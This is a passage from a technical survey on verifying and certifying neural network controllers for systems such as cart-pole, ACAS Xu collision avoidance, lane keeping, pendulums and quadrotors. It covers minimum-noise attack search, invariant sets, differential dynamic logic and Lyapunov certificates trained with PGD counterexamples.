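On the cart-pole, a gap remained between the certificate and the attack. An exhaustive search can close such a gap because it covers every allowed state or disturbance of a model. Unless it runs out of time, it either finds a violation or proves that none exists. Exhaustive searches now exist for noisy sensors, lane keeping and airborne collision avoidance. Each is feasible only because it restricts the problem, and its result holds only within that restriction.

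### The least noise that causes a failure

A noisy sensor can produce too many readings to list, but a controller may have only a few actions. The standard cart-pole benchmark has two, a push to the left and a push to the right. From a given state, two sensor errors that produce the same push also produce the same next state, so each state has at most as many successors as there are actions. Each successor is assigned the smallest sensor error that makes the network choose the action leading to it.

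A search method from 2023 builds a tree of these successors to find the least noise that makes a run fail. In a simple example, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the controller applies −1 when the reading is above 0.4, +1 when it is below −0.4, and 0 in between. At exactly ±0.4, the attacker may choose either adjacent action. The run starts at x = 1.5, lasts two steps and fails if |x| exceeds 2.

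Without noise the controller applies −1 and the state moves to 0.8. An error of 1.1 lowers the reading to 0.4, so the controller applies 0 and the state moves to 1.8. An error of 1.9 makes the controller push the wrong way, and the state jumps to 2.8. The noise limit applies to each step separately, so the noise of a run is its largest single error. The search always continues with the state that it can reach with the least noise:

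| Order | Run | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 → 0.8 → −0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 → 0.8 → 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 → 1.8 → 1.16 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 → 0.8 → 1.96 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.5 → 1.8 → 2.16 (fails) | 1.4 |

The first failure the search reaches has the least noise of any failure. A failing run with less noise would consist entirely of steps with errors below 1.4, and the search explores all of those before it accepts a step with an error of 1.4. An interrupted search is also useful. At the fourth row, for example, it has proved that every two-step run with errors below 1.1 is safe.

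The size of the error needed to drive the state out of the safe set depends on the horizon. With a third step, the state can go from 1.5 to 0.8, 0.96 and then 2.15 with no error larger than 1.36. At any horizon, at least one error must reach 1.23, because the last step must start either above 0.83 with a push of +1, which takes an error of at least 1.23, or above 1.67 with no push, which takes at least 1.26. This argument is an invariant-set certificate for |x| ≤ 2, since it shows that smaller errors cannot move the state out of that set.

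In a real network, finding the smallest change in the readings that produces a given action is a verification problem. The tree search uses the verifier nnenum to check whether the network chooses that action anywhere in a box of readings around the true one. If it does, nnenum returns such a reading, and the search repeats the check on a smaller box. Repeated halving gives the smallest change to within 0.01 per cent of each variable's range. Unlike the sign-matching attack on the cart-pole, the tree search accounts for the whole network.

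The tree can also grow backwards from a failure. Collision avoidance has far more possible starting states than collisions, so the developers began with a collision and listed the states that could have come before it, until they reached one that counted as safe. The backward search needs no limit on the number of steps, because with enough noise it always reaches a safe state.

The guarantee covers only one start or end state at a time. To find the weakest point in a whole set, the developers used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the thresholds already found to choose the next state to try. It needed about 110 searches to approach the lowest threshold in the collision-avoidance system, while random sampling needed more than 200. But it often missed the lowest value on their grid of test states, 0.63 per cent, and returned the second lowest, 0.65 per cent, because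 the threshold jumps near the minimum. The result for a set of states is therefore again an attack margin, not a proof.

### Four systems and three other attacks

The developers tested the search on the cart-pole, a simulated lunar lander and two aircraft systems. One aircraft system, ACAS Xu, gives an unmanned aircraft turn instructions to avoid another aircraft. In the other, a wingman has to join a lead aircraft in formation without hitting it.

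They say in summary that noise of under 1 per cent of each variable's range is enough to cause a failure, but some of their detailed results are higher. ACAS Xu could fail at 0.63 per cent, but failure in the formation task required at least 7.1 per cent, a position error of just under 100 feet. In the cart-pole runs used to compare attacks, the minimum was 1.6 per cent.

ACAS Xu was most vulnerable to noise in the angle to the other aircraft. Noise in that angle alone could cause a failure at 1.4 per cent of the angle's range, or about 5 degrees, while noise in either of the other two inputs alone had to be much larger. None of the minimum-noise failures in any system came from a single wrong reading. In the two aircraft systems, most of these failures required more than three quarters of the readings to be wrong, so a test that disturbed one reading at a time by these amounts would have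 found no failures.

An exact minimum makes it possible to measure how good other attacks are. The developers ran three attacks from reinforcement learning on the cart-pole, 50 times each, with runs of up to 15 steps:

| Method | Least noise with any success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Second network trained to choose the noise | 1.65% | 2.5% |
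| Planned attack on the most critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| PGD at moments when the controller strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |

Someone who had only the last attack, and not the exact value, would have estimated the attack margin nine times too high. The trained attacker came within about 3 per cent of the minimum, which is strong evidence that learned attacks can be nearly optimal on a small problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two attacks, because they aim to disturb few steps rather than to keep the noise small. Even so, they usually disturbed about eight steps, and the tree search found failures with as few as six.

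The number of possible runs limits the method. Two actions over 15 steps give 32,768 runs, which is manageable. The formation task has 16 combinations of rudder and throttle, so 15 steps would give about 10¹⁸. The search visits only the paths that need the least noise, but its developers acknowledge that it fails when too many paths remain. Fifteen steps of the cart-pole benchmark also last only 0.3 seconds, so the 1.6 per cent is an upper bound on the noise the controller could tolerate over a longer run.

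The exact search cannot handle controllers with continuous outputs. The formation controller had continuous outputs, so the developers trained a version with 16 actions for the test. When they replayed the harmful readings on the continuous controller, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but never collided. The exact minimum for the 16-action controller therefore did not hold for the continuous one.

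### Lane keeping when the road is visible

An invariant set removes the limit on the number of steps and can also handle continuous steering. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to cars. In its lane-keeping model, the car's distance from the centre line changes at a rate of v(θ − θr), where v is the car's speed, θ its direction and θr the direction of the road. The controller chooses how sharply the car turns, and the road acts as the disturbance.

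Nenchev and colleagues first compute a controlled invariant set, in which every state has at least one steering command that keeps the next state in the set for any allowed road. This step doesn't involve the network. A verifier then searches the set for a state where the network's own command could let the car leave it. If there is no such state, the network keeps the car in the lane indefinitely. They checked seven types of driving controller this way, some neural and some conventional, and each check took minutes on a standard workstation.

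The result depends on what the controller knows about the road. If the invariant set has to allow for any road direction at the next step, the analysis treats every bend as unexpected, although a camera normally shows the bend in advance. The scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ ε, illustrates the difference. If the controller must choose u before it knows w, a set |x| ≤ c can be invariant only if c ≥ ε, because w alone can move the next state by up to ε in either direction. The largest control input must also be enough to keep a state at the edge from leaving the set, so 1.2c − 1 + ε ≤ c. Together these conditions require ε ≤ 5/6, or about 0.83. If the controller knows w one step ahead, it can cancel w. Then only the second condition remains, and a loop that starts at 0 can tolerate disturbances up to 1.

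A check that ignores this knowledge produces false alarms. For example, the controller u = −clip(x + w, −1, 1) reads the coming disturbance w. With ε = 0.9 and a start at x = 0, the state never moves, because u cancels w exactly. But if the verifier treats the w that the controller reads and the w that acts on the plant as independent, it can set the first to −0.9 and the second to +0.9. The state then goes from 0 to 1.8 and then to 2.16, which is outside the safe set, although this run can't happen as long as the reading is correct.

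A safety framework for neural controllers in model predictive control removes such alarms by treating the reference trajectory as a preview of the disturbance. The controller plans along this trajectory, which in lane keeping is the sensed course of the road. The framework builds a controlled invariant set for disturbances known in advance, which is larger than the set for adversarial disturbances and contains it. It then expresses safety as conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, which a network verifier can check.

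The additional states can matter in practice. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) simulates a car with preview of the next five disturbances from the road, starting in a state that is safe only with this preview. A controller restricted to the commands that the preview set allows kept the car in the lane throughout the simulation, while a controller restricted by the largest set without preview let it leave the lane at the second step. The set without preview did not guarantee safety from that state, so the failure is not surprising, but it shows that the set was too small.

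With the preview included, the framework found counterexamples for three neural lane-keeping controllers within minutes. Such counterexamples can exist even when a controller matches the performance of model predictive control under ordinary conditions. A likely reason is that average performance is a poor guide to behaviour at the edge of an invariant set, where there may be only one safe command. In the scalar loop without preview and with ε = 0.6, the only command that keeps x = 2 inside |x| ≤ 2 is u = −1. A network that outputs −0.97 there is only 3 per cent off, but the next state can be 2.03. On the smaller set |x| ≤ 1, the same error is harmless.

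To find failures, the earlier paper *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) simulates lane-keeping controllers on generated roads, with starting states taken from the boundary of a controlled invariant set. For cruise control, starting at the boundary mainly exposed failures soon after the start, while the generated disturbances exposed failures that build up over time. This sampling is not exhaustive, unlike a verifier's search.

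A counterexample in these checks usually shows more than a failed proof. If the set is the largest controlled invariant set, then once the state leaves it, some sequence of disturbances forces a safety violation whatever the controller does. The counterexample is then the start of a failing trajectory, provided the car can be in that state. If the set is only an inner approximation, which is often all that can be computed, the car may leave it and still be safe.

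Computing the set can take the most computation, since the amount needed may grow exponentially with the size of the model. However, the set has to be computed only once, and checking the network is a separate step. The framework reportedly scales to networks of practical size. The remaining weakness is the preview, because if an attacker can falsify the sensed road, the run from 0 to 2.16 is no longer a false alarm.

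### A proved envelope as a specification for the network

The lane-keeping sets of Nenchev and colleagues are polytopes, regions with flat sides, and their model moves in discrete time steps. Many safety conditions do not fit this form. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed. Control theorists have already proved which actions are safe for some systems with such conditions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) transfer these proofs to neural controllers with a method called VerSAILLE.

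The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine a controller's decisions with differential equations for the plant. They cover a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state, rather than a single controller. Suppose a car approaches the car ahead at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a decision every second. Full braking takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. Coasting for a second uses another 10 metres, so the envelope can allow it only if the gap is more than 20 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for a second uses 11 metres and raises the braking distance to 14.4 metres, so it requires a gap of more than 25.4 metres.

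The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check a proof that a car which always chooses an allowed action never crashes, however long the trip. The proof rests on an invariant: the gap always exceeds the braking distance. Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when the chosen action is allowed. The property to verify is then

if the state satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

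If the property holds, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network, by induction. The run starts inside the invariant, the network chooses an allowed action, and the envelope's proof ensures that the invariant still holds at the next decision. The property contains no differential equations, so the network verifier does not have to simulate the car.

Standard verifiers still cannot check this property, because they accept only linear conditions and the braking distance is quadratic. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which works in four steps:

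1. Bound each nonlinear condition by straight lines.
2. Divide the inputs into regions according to which conditions hold there, and collect all the forbidden outputs for a region in one query. The verifier then doesn't have to analyse the same region repeatedly.
3. Run a network verifier on each query. If it finds a counterexample, extend this to the whole region in which the same ReLUs are active. The network is a linear function there.
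4. Put that linear function into the original nonlinear condition and let an exact solver decide whether the region contains a real violation.

The last step is necessary because the linear check includes some states that the invariant excludes. For relative speeds v between 0 and 10, the car's braking distance is v²/10. The lines 0 and 2v − 10 lie on or below this curve so that the check includes every state in the invariant. At v = 5, both lines are zero, but the braking distance is 2.5 metres. The linear check therefore includes the state in which the car is 1 metre from the one ahead and closing at 5 metres per second, even though no network could prevent a crash from there. The exact solver finds that this state lies outside the invariant and discards it.

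Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists within the chosen input ranges. With enough time, it therefore always reaches a definite answer for ReLU networks.

### Vertical collision avoidance

The main test used a set of networks for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Networks for ACAS X had passed verification before, but Teuber and colleagues point out that those checks covered only selected relations between inputs and outputs. Other researchers later found flights in which networks with "verified" properties led to near collisions.

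Each previous advisory has its own network with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues used a published envelope for this system and considered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times to the possible collision of 6 to 40 seconds. They left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
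|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
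| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

In the two safe scenarios, a flight that starts within the invariant never reaches a near collision by following the advisories, however long it lasts. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact solver, because the linear check alone produced false counterexamples. The result does not extend to intruders that climb or descend, for which a non-exhaustive search found counterexamples even in the two scenarios that were safe in level flight.

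In the six unsafe scenarios, Mosaic enumerated every region with a violation, almost 114,000 in total. The number of regions does not measure the danger, since each region is one linear piece of the network and may be tiny. But a complete list shows where the network needs more training or where a backup controller should take over, which a single counterexample cannot do. A violation means the network's action was outside the envelope. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent at the same rate, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

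Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in wind. It performed very well on average in simulation, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The eight collision-avoidance analyses took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. Without the second step of Mosaic, they could have required up to 39 trillion queries instead of 19,000. The adaptive cruise-control networks took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. But in the worst case, the number of linear pieces doubles with every additional ReLU, and the computation needed by the exact solver grows even faster with the number of inputs. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 ReLUs. According to them, comparable methods for unlimited time handle no more than 30 neurons. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they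 check only a tiny neighbourhood around one input, whereas Mosaic covers the full input range.

VerSAILLE also needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. The collision-avoidance proofs assume exact sensor readings, so they do not rule out failures from noise like those the tree search found in ACAS Xu. Even tiny rounding errors can make some proved envelopes unsafe, so *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) extends the method to finite-precision errors.

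## A pendulum and a quadrotor trained with gradient attacks

Mosaic can list every region in which a finished network violates its envelope, but it does not repair the network. Counterexample-guided synthesis combines search and repair by alternating between finding states that violate a certificate's inequality and retraining the controller and certificate together, until no violations remain.

Early methods for training certified neural controllers used a solver that either finds a state violating the stability conditions or proves that none exists. The solver had to run in every round of training, which limited these methods to small systems. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead searched for violations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is fast but cannot prove that there are none, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN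 only after training. They obtained certified controllers for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and concluded that fast attacks are enough to guide training.

### Counterexamples from a solver

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a neural Lyapunov function V together with a controller. Their plants run in continuous time, so V must be positive away from the target and its rate of change along the motion must be negative. Gradient descent adjusts V and the controller to reduce violations of these conditions at 500 to 1,000 sampled states. Then dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities over the real numbers, searches the whole domain for a violating state. Any state it finds is added to the samples, and training resumes.

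dReal can be wrong in one direction only. If it reports that no state violates the conditions, none does. If it reports a violating state, that state may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. Such a false alarm is harmless, because it just adds a sample. As in other Lyapunov proofs, the guarantee leaves out a small ball around the target.

The controllers were almost always linear, and training started from the linear-quadratic regulator. For two of the four systems, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. When other researchers reran the method on a pendulum, it succeeded in every run without a limit on the motor's torque, but in only 20 per cent of runs with one.

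Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, made the controller a neural network too. They also fitted a third network to simulations of the plant, which made the whole closed loop piecewise linear. A mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, can describe this loop exactly, using one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that may be on or off. Solving the program finds the state with the largest violation. In the worst case, the solver's work doubles with every additional ReLU. Training took up to 3 hours for a pendulum, a day for a planar quadrotor with 6 state variables, and 3 days for a quadrotor in three dimensions with 12.

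Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using the counterexamples their solver found: storing them and training on all of them, or repeatedly reducing the single worst violation. Training on stored counterexamples was far faster for the pendulum, but for the 12-state quadrotor it had not finished after five days, while reducing the worst violation took about 66 hours. They suspect that the networks learned the stored states and developed new violations elsewhere. They ran the largest system only three times and call the comparison inconclusive.

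The fitted plant also weakened the certificate, because the proof covered only the fitted model. A more accurate plant network would have been too large for the solver. On the 12-state quadrotor, V sometimes rose along runs simulated with the original equations, although those runs still converged.

PGD entered training with Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. They bound the plant's own equations between straight lines and keep a mixed-integer solver, but call it only after many rounds in which PGD supplies the counterexamples. If the solver finds another violation, that state stays in the training set for good. To measure what PGD contributes, they also trained with the solver alone:

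| | PGD and solver | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: average time | 8 s | over 300 s |
| Pendulum: successful runs | 100% | 80% |
| Path following: average time | 10–14 s | over 550 s |
| Path following: successful runs | 100% | 10% |

Besides saving time, PGD probably reduces the overfitting that Dai and colleagues suspected. Its counterexamples are less extreme than the solver's, but there are many more of them, spread over the whole region.

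### A condition for the level set only

Like Ledesma Martin and Pauli, all these researchers require V to fall throughout a chosen region, usually a box. They then certify the largest level set inside it, the set of states with V below some value. The verifier has to check the whole box, but the guarantee covers only the level set. For the pendulum of Wu and colleagues, the box has an area of 576 in the units of the state, and the certified region averaged 61. For their cart-pole, the box has a volume of 16, and the certified region averaged 0.021, about a thousandth of the box.

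Yang and colleagues check the same kind of box but excuse the states that will not be part of the certified region. Write B for the box, x for a state and x⁺ for the next state. Every x in B must satisfy

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B, or else V(x) ≥ ρ.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues takes its condition from this work. The certified region S consists of the states in B with V below ρ. For a state in S, the second alternative is false, so the first must hold. The next state is then in B with a smaller V, so it is also in S. By induction, the state never leaves S, and because V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, the state converges to the target. V must be positive away from the target, but Yang and colleagues' formula for V ensures this, so the verifier does not have to check it.

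The paper's example is a plant with two state variables, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t), and the controller u = −x, so the next state is 0.9x. If V is the squared distance from the origin, it falls to 0.81 of its value at each step, a larger drop than κ = 0.1 requires. The box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The smallest V on its edge is 1, at the middle of each side, so the older methods certify a disc of radius 1, with an area of 3.14. But the loop also converges from the corners, where V is 2, without leaving the box. With any ρ above 2, the restricted condition certifies the whole box, which has an area of 4.

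The requirement that x⁺ stay in the box is essential. Suppose another controller also turned the state by 45 degrees at each step. From the corner (1, 1), the next state would be (0, 1.27). V falls from 2 to 1.62, but the state is now outside the box, where nothing has been checked. The largest valid ρ for this loop is 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The certified region is then a disc of radius 1.11 with four slices cut off by the sides of the box, which is still larger than the disc of radius 1.

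Yang and colleagues also object that the regions certified by earlier methods might not be invariant, because in discrete time a state can jump across the edge of the box and land at a point where V is small but unchecked. This objection applies to Dai and colleagues, who computed the smallest V on the edge alone. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the minimum over a ring around the box, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. The problem does not arise in the method of Chang and colleagues, which works in continuous time, where the state cannot jump.

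### Violations at states that need no guarantee

A pendulum with a weak motor shows why it can be impossible for V to decrease over a whole box. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the torque limit is mgl/3, where mgl is the torque of gravity on a horizontal pendulum. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to 19.5 degrees from upright, but the box extends to 72 degrees. If the pendulum is at rest close to upright, any working controller pushes it back. If it is at rest at 72 degrees, gravity exerts 0.95mgl and it falls further. If the controller's output changes continuously with the angle, the torques from the motor and gravity cancel exactly at some angle in between, so a pendulum at rest there stays where it is and V cannot decrease.

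Training cannot remove this violation for any controller or any V. PGD would keep finding states near that angle, and adding them to the training set would push the networks towards a condition they cannot satisfy. The restricted condition removes the conflict, because training can raise V above ρ at these states. The older tests by Wu and colleagues did not have this problem, because their torque limit of 8.15mgl let the motor overcome gravity at any angle. They could therefore verify decrease over a box of almost two full turns in each direction.

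Yang and colleagues tried both conditions on the planar quadrotor. When they required V to fall over the whole box, PGD found counterexamples throughout training, so at no point could the controller have passed verification. With the restricted condition, they obtained a certificate. The box includes every combination of tilts of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 4 metres per second in both directions. A quadrotor at the edge of the box that moves outward at full speed is outside at the next step. That state cannot belong to a region that the closed loop never leaves, but the whole-box condition still required V to fall there.

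The share of such states grows with the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues used a quadratic V for the quadrotor, so its level sets are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid inside a box fills at most 79 per cent of it with two variables, 8 per cent with six and 1.6 per cent with eight. Under the old condition, the inequality had to hold in over nine tenths of the six-dimensional box even though satisfying it there could not enlarge the certified region.

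Still, the old condition can be met on a quadrotor. In 2021, Dai and colleagues reported a proof that a neural V decreases over almost exactly the same box, using a fitted plant model. They also simulated 10,000 runs from a slightly larger box with the original equations, and 9,996 converged with the neural controller, compared with 8,078 with the linear-quadratic regulator. If the thrust limits were similar, most of the states where PGD found violations were probably recoverable, and the difficulty was the quadratic V, which can rise for a while even on a run that converges. Yang and colleagues' result therefore shows only that their own networks and training could not meet the old condition.

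*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) still begins by searching the whole domain for counterexamples, but only to find a working controller. This first stage trains on the counterexamples until fewer than 1 per cent of searches end in a violation and the stored set has not grown for 100 rounds. A second stage then concentrates on a level set and enlarges it. Violations left after the first stage need not matter if they lie outside the final region.

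### Training with PGD

Each round of Yang and colleagues' training goes as follows:

1. Sample points on the boundary of the box and use PGD to move them along it to where V is smallest. Multiply the smallest value found by a factor γ to get ρ.
2. Sample states in the box and use PGD to move them to where they most violate the restricted condition.
3. Add the resulting states to the stored set.
4. Retrain the controller and V by gradient descent on all stored states.

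They begin with a small box and gradually enlarge it. With γ = 1, the certified region would touch the boundary only where V is smallest. They use values above 1 so the region can press against the sides of the box, as in the single-integrator example.

PGD needs a single number that measures the violation. At each state, Yang and colleagues compute how far V(x⁺) exceeds its permitted value, plus a penalty if x⁺ is outside the box. They also compute how far V(x) is below ρ. The violation is the smaller of these two numbers, or zero if the smaller one is negative. Reducing either number to zero satisfies the condition, and training follows the gradient of the smaller one.

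The scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with a control force of at most 1, shows both cases. Take V = |x|, κ = 0.05, a box of |x| ≤ 6 and a current ρ of 5.8:

| State | V at the next step | Permitted value | Excess | Distance below ρ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.225 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.275 | 0.125 | 1.3 | 0.125 |

At 5.5 the state diverges whatever the controller does. Training raises V there, which takes the state out of the certified region. At 4.5 training pushes V to fall faster. The controller is already at full force, so the improvement has to come from changing V. With |x|³ in place of |x|, the same step from 4.5 to 4.4 lowers V by 6.5 per cent, which is enough. This is one reason to train the certificate along with the controller.

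If training only reduced violations, it could exclude nearly every state from the certified region. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states they want in the region and penalize each one where V exceeds ρ. They take these states from a level set of a Lyapunov function for the linear-quadratic regulator, because scattered states would require conflicting shapes for the region. Once the region is reasonably large, they choose new states slightly outside it.

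Another penalty, on the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights, is meant to make the network easier to verify, not to reduce violations. A network may satisfy the condition everywhere and still be impossible to verify in reasonable time because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Smaller weights make the network's output change less steeply, which tends to tighten the bounds.

### Bisecting the level

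The ρ from training is an estimate, since PGD may have missed the lowest point on the boundary or a violation inside. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the restricted condition for this ρ. If the check succeeds, Yang and colleagues multiply ρ by a fixed factor until it fails, and if it fails, they divide by that factor until it succeeds. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between the highest success and the lowest failure. This search works because lowering ρ only exempts more states from the condition, so a condition that holds at one level holds at every lower one.

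In the scalar loop with V = |x| and κ = 0.05, suppose the estimate is 3 and the factor is 2. The check succeeds at 3 and fails at 6. It then fails at 4.5, succeeds at 3.75, fails at 4.125 and succeeds at 3.94. The tested values approach 4, where V falls by exactly 5 per cent per step. The loop converges from every state below 5, and a smaller κ would bring the certified region closer to that limit.

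PGD can provide an upper limit for the same search. Every state at which V fails to fall, or from which the loop leaves the box, must have V of at least ρ. No proof with this controller and this V can therefore certify a level above the lowest V among the violations that PGD finds. The published results do not include the gap between that limit and the certified level, so they do not show how much of the region was lost to loose bounds. The region from which the loop converges is clearly larger than the certified one, because many simulated pendulum runs that start outside it also converge.

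Yang and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle all the nonlinear operations in their systems, such as sines and cosines. They also changed the splitting rule to give priority to cutting the box at the target, where the bounds must be tightest.

### Certified regions and verification times

In three of the five systems, the controller reads the whole state. In the other two, the controller reads only part of the state, and a second network, called an observer, estimates the rest. The observer predicts the next state from a model of the plant and corrects the prediction using the difference between the expected and actual sensor readings. Since the estimate may be wrong at first, the proof has to include the estimation errors as additional state variables, which doubles the dimension.

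| System | Controller reads | Variables in the proof | Box | Torque limit | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | ±12 rad | 8.15mgl | 33 s |
| Path-following vehicle | full state | 2 | ±3 | – | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | ±0.75 m, ±90° | – | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | angle | 4 | ±72°, error ±18° | mgl/3 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | ±0.1 m, ±36°, errors ±0.05 m and ±18° | – | 8.9 h |

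The boxes also limit the speeds. The quadrotor's task is to stay at a constant height. Its lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays. Methods based on polynomials cannot handle this sensor, because each reading depends on the cosine of the tilt and is capped at 5 metres. Yang and colleagues say these are the first formal certificates for neural controllers that have to estimate their state. The networks are small; the quadrotor's controller and observer each have two layers of eight neurons.

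For the state-feedback pendulum and the vehicle, the certified region contains those of all earlier methods and extends beyond them. The comparison with Wu and colleagues is fair because it uses the same boxes and the best network they released. Chang and colleagues verified a disc of radius 6 for the pendulum, while the new box reaches 12, so part of the difference in region size comes from the choice of domain. Yang and colleagues also certified regions for the pendulum with a tighter torque limit of 1.02mgl using full state readings, and with a looser limit of 1.36mgl using angle readings alone.

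Applying the new condition to networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code separated its effect from that of the new training. The certified regions for the pendulum and the vehicle grew without retraining. Verification with α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds for the cart-pole, compared with 448 for the mixed-integer solver. α,β-CROWN was also nine times as fast for a six-variable aircraft model, although a coding error in the baseline had made the region too small in both cases. The mixed-integer solver was slightly faster for the pendulum, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its 11 seconds starting up.

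All these certificates assume exact sensors and a plant without disturbances. Only the starting state and its estimate are uncertain.

### How far cheap attacks suffice

Yang and colleagues report five systems that passed verification although no verifier was used in training. For the lidar quadrotor, PGD soon stopped finding violations during training, and α,β-CROWN then confirmed a region. These results support the claim that solver counterexamples are unnecessary for systems of this size. They don't show how reliable the method is, because Yang and colleagues, unlike Wu and colleagues, give no success rate over repeated runs. Yang and colleagues also didn't train the same networks with counterexamples from a verifier, so they didn't measure the effect of leaving it out.

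Training also included a weight penalty, which makes the networks easier to verify. PGD attacks cannot do this because they test only whether the condition fails, not how tightly a verifier can bound it. Yang and colleagues therefore make their claim for attacks combined with regularization. Training on guaranteed bounds would penalise loose bounds directly.

The final proof covers the states that PGD never reached. A region that spans 1 per cent of the box in each of six directions fills a trillionth of its volume, so random starting points almost never land in it. PGD finds a violation there only if the gradient leads to it from far away. Without the proof, nobody could tell a controller with no violations from one whose violations are confined to a few small regions.

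If the proof fails, the bisection lowers ρ, so the certified region usually shrinks. The loss can be severe in high dimensions. If V is quadratic and its level set lies inside the box, halving ρ leaves half the region with two variables, an eighth with six and a sixteenth with eight. If a violation lies very close to the target, no useful ρ remains and the networks need more training.

Unlike Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Yang and colleagues' has no step that returns to training after a failed proof. Such a step would be easy to add, because α,β-CROWN often finds a violating state when it falsifies a condition, and that state could join the stored set. If the verifier runs out of time, however, there is no violating state to store, and the remedies are a smaller network, a stronger weight penalty or more computing time.

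Verification time is the main obstacle to larger systems. Cutting every side of the box into ten parts gives 100 pieces with two variables, a million with six and 100 million with eight. The verifier cuts only where its bounds are too loose, so it makes fewer pieces than this, but their number grows in a similar way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that eight dimensions is still moderate, and they have not tried sensors such as cameras. Adding an observer for a quadrotor in three dimensions would raise the number of variables from 12 to 24.

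The 12-state quadrotor of Dai and colleagues shows that the limit on the number of state variables depends on the method. Their solver splits the problem by ReLU, so its work depends mainly on the size of the networks and less directly on the number of state variables. But it needed a neural network in place of the plant's equations, and the Lyapunov function V did not always decrease under the original equations. α,β-CROWN works with the plant's own equations, including the sines and cosines, but this has so far limited it to about eight state variables.

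## A pendulum with disturbance torque and uncertain gain

In their certificates, Yang and colleagues assume that no outside disturbance acts on the plant and that the motor delivers exactly the torque the controller commands. Junnarkar and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time for a pendulum whose motor is barely stronger than gravity. In their first experiment, an outside torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum. In the second, the delivered torque may be up to 25 per cent weaker or stronger than the command. Like Yang and colleagues, they use counterexample-guided synthesis, with PGD during training and α,β-CROWN afterwards, and they report the gap between the attack and verification results.

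*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* points out that disturbances make both training and verification harder, because a single function V must then satisfy its inequality under every allowed disturbance.

### Storage functions and supply rates

A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step. Under a disturbance that never ends this is impossible near the target, because a push can always move a resting pendulum away from it. Dissipativity replaces the constant fall with a budget. The function V, now called a storage function, measures something like the energy stored in the loop. A second function, the supply rate s, limits how much V may rise at each step. Write d for the disturbance and e for the performance output, the signal that the designer wants to keep small. The loop is dissipative if, over any number of steps K,

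V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ s(d(0), e(0)) + … + s(d(K−1), e(K−1)).

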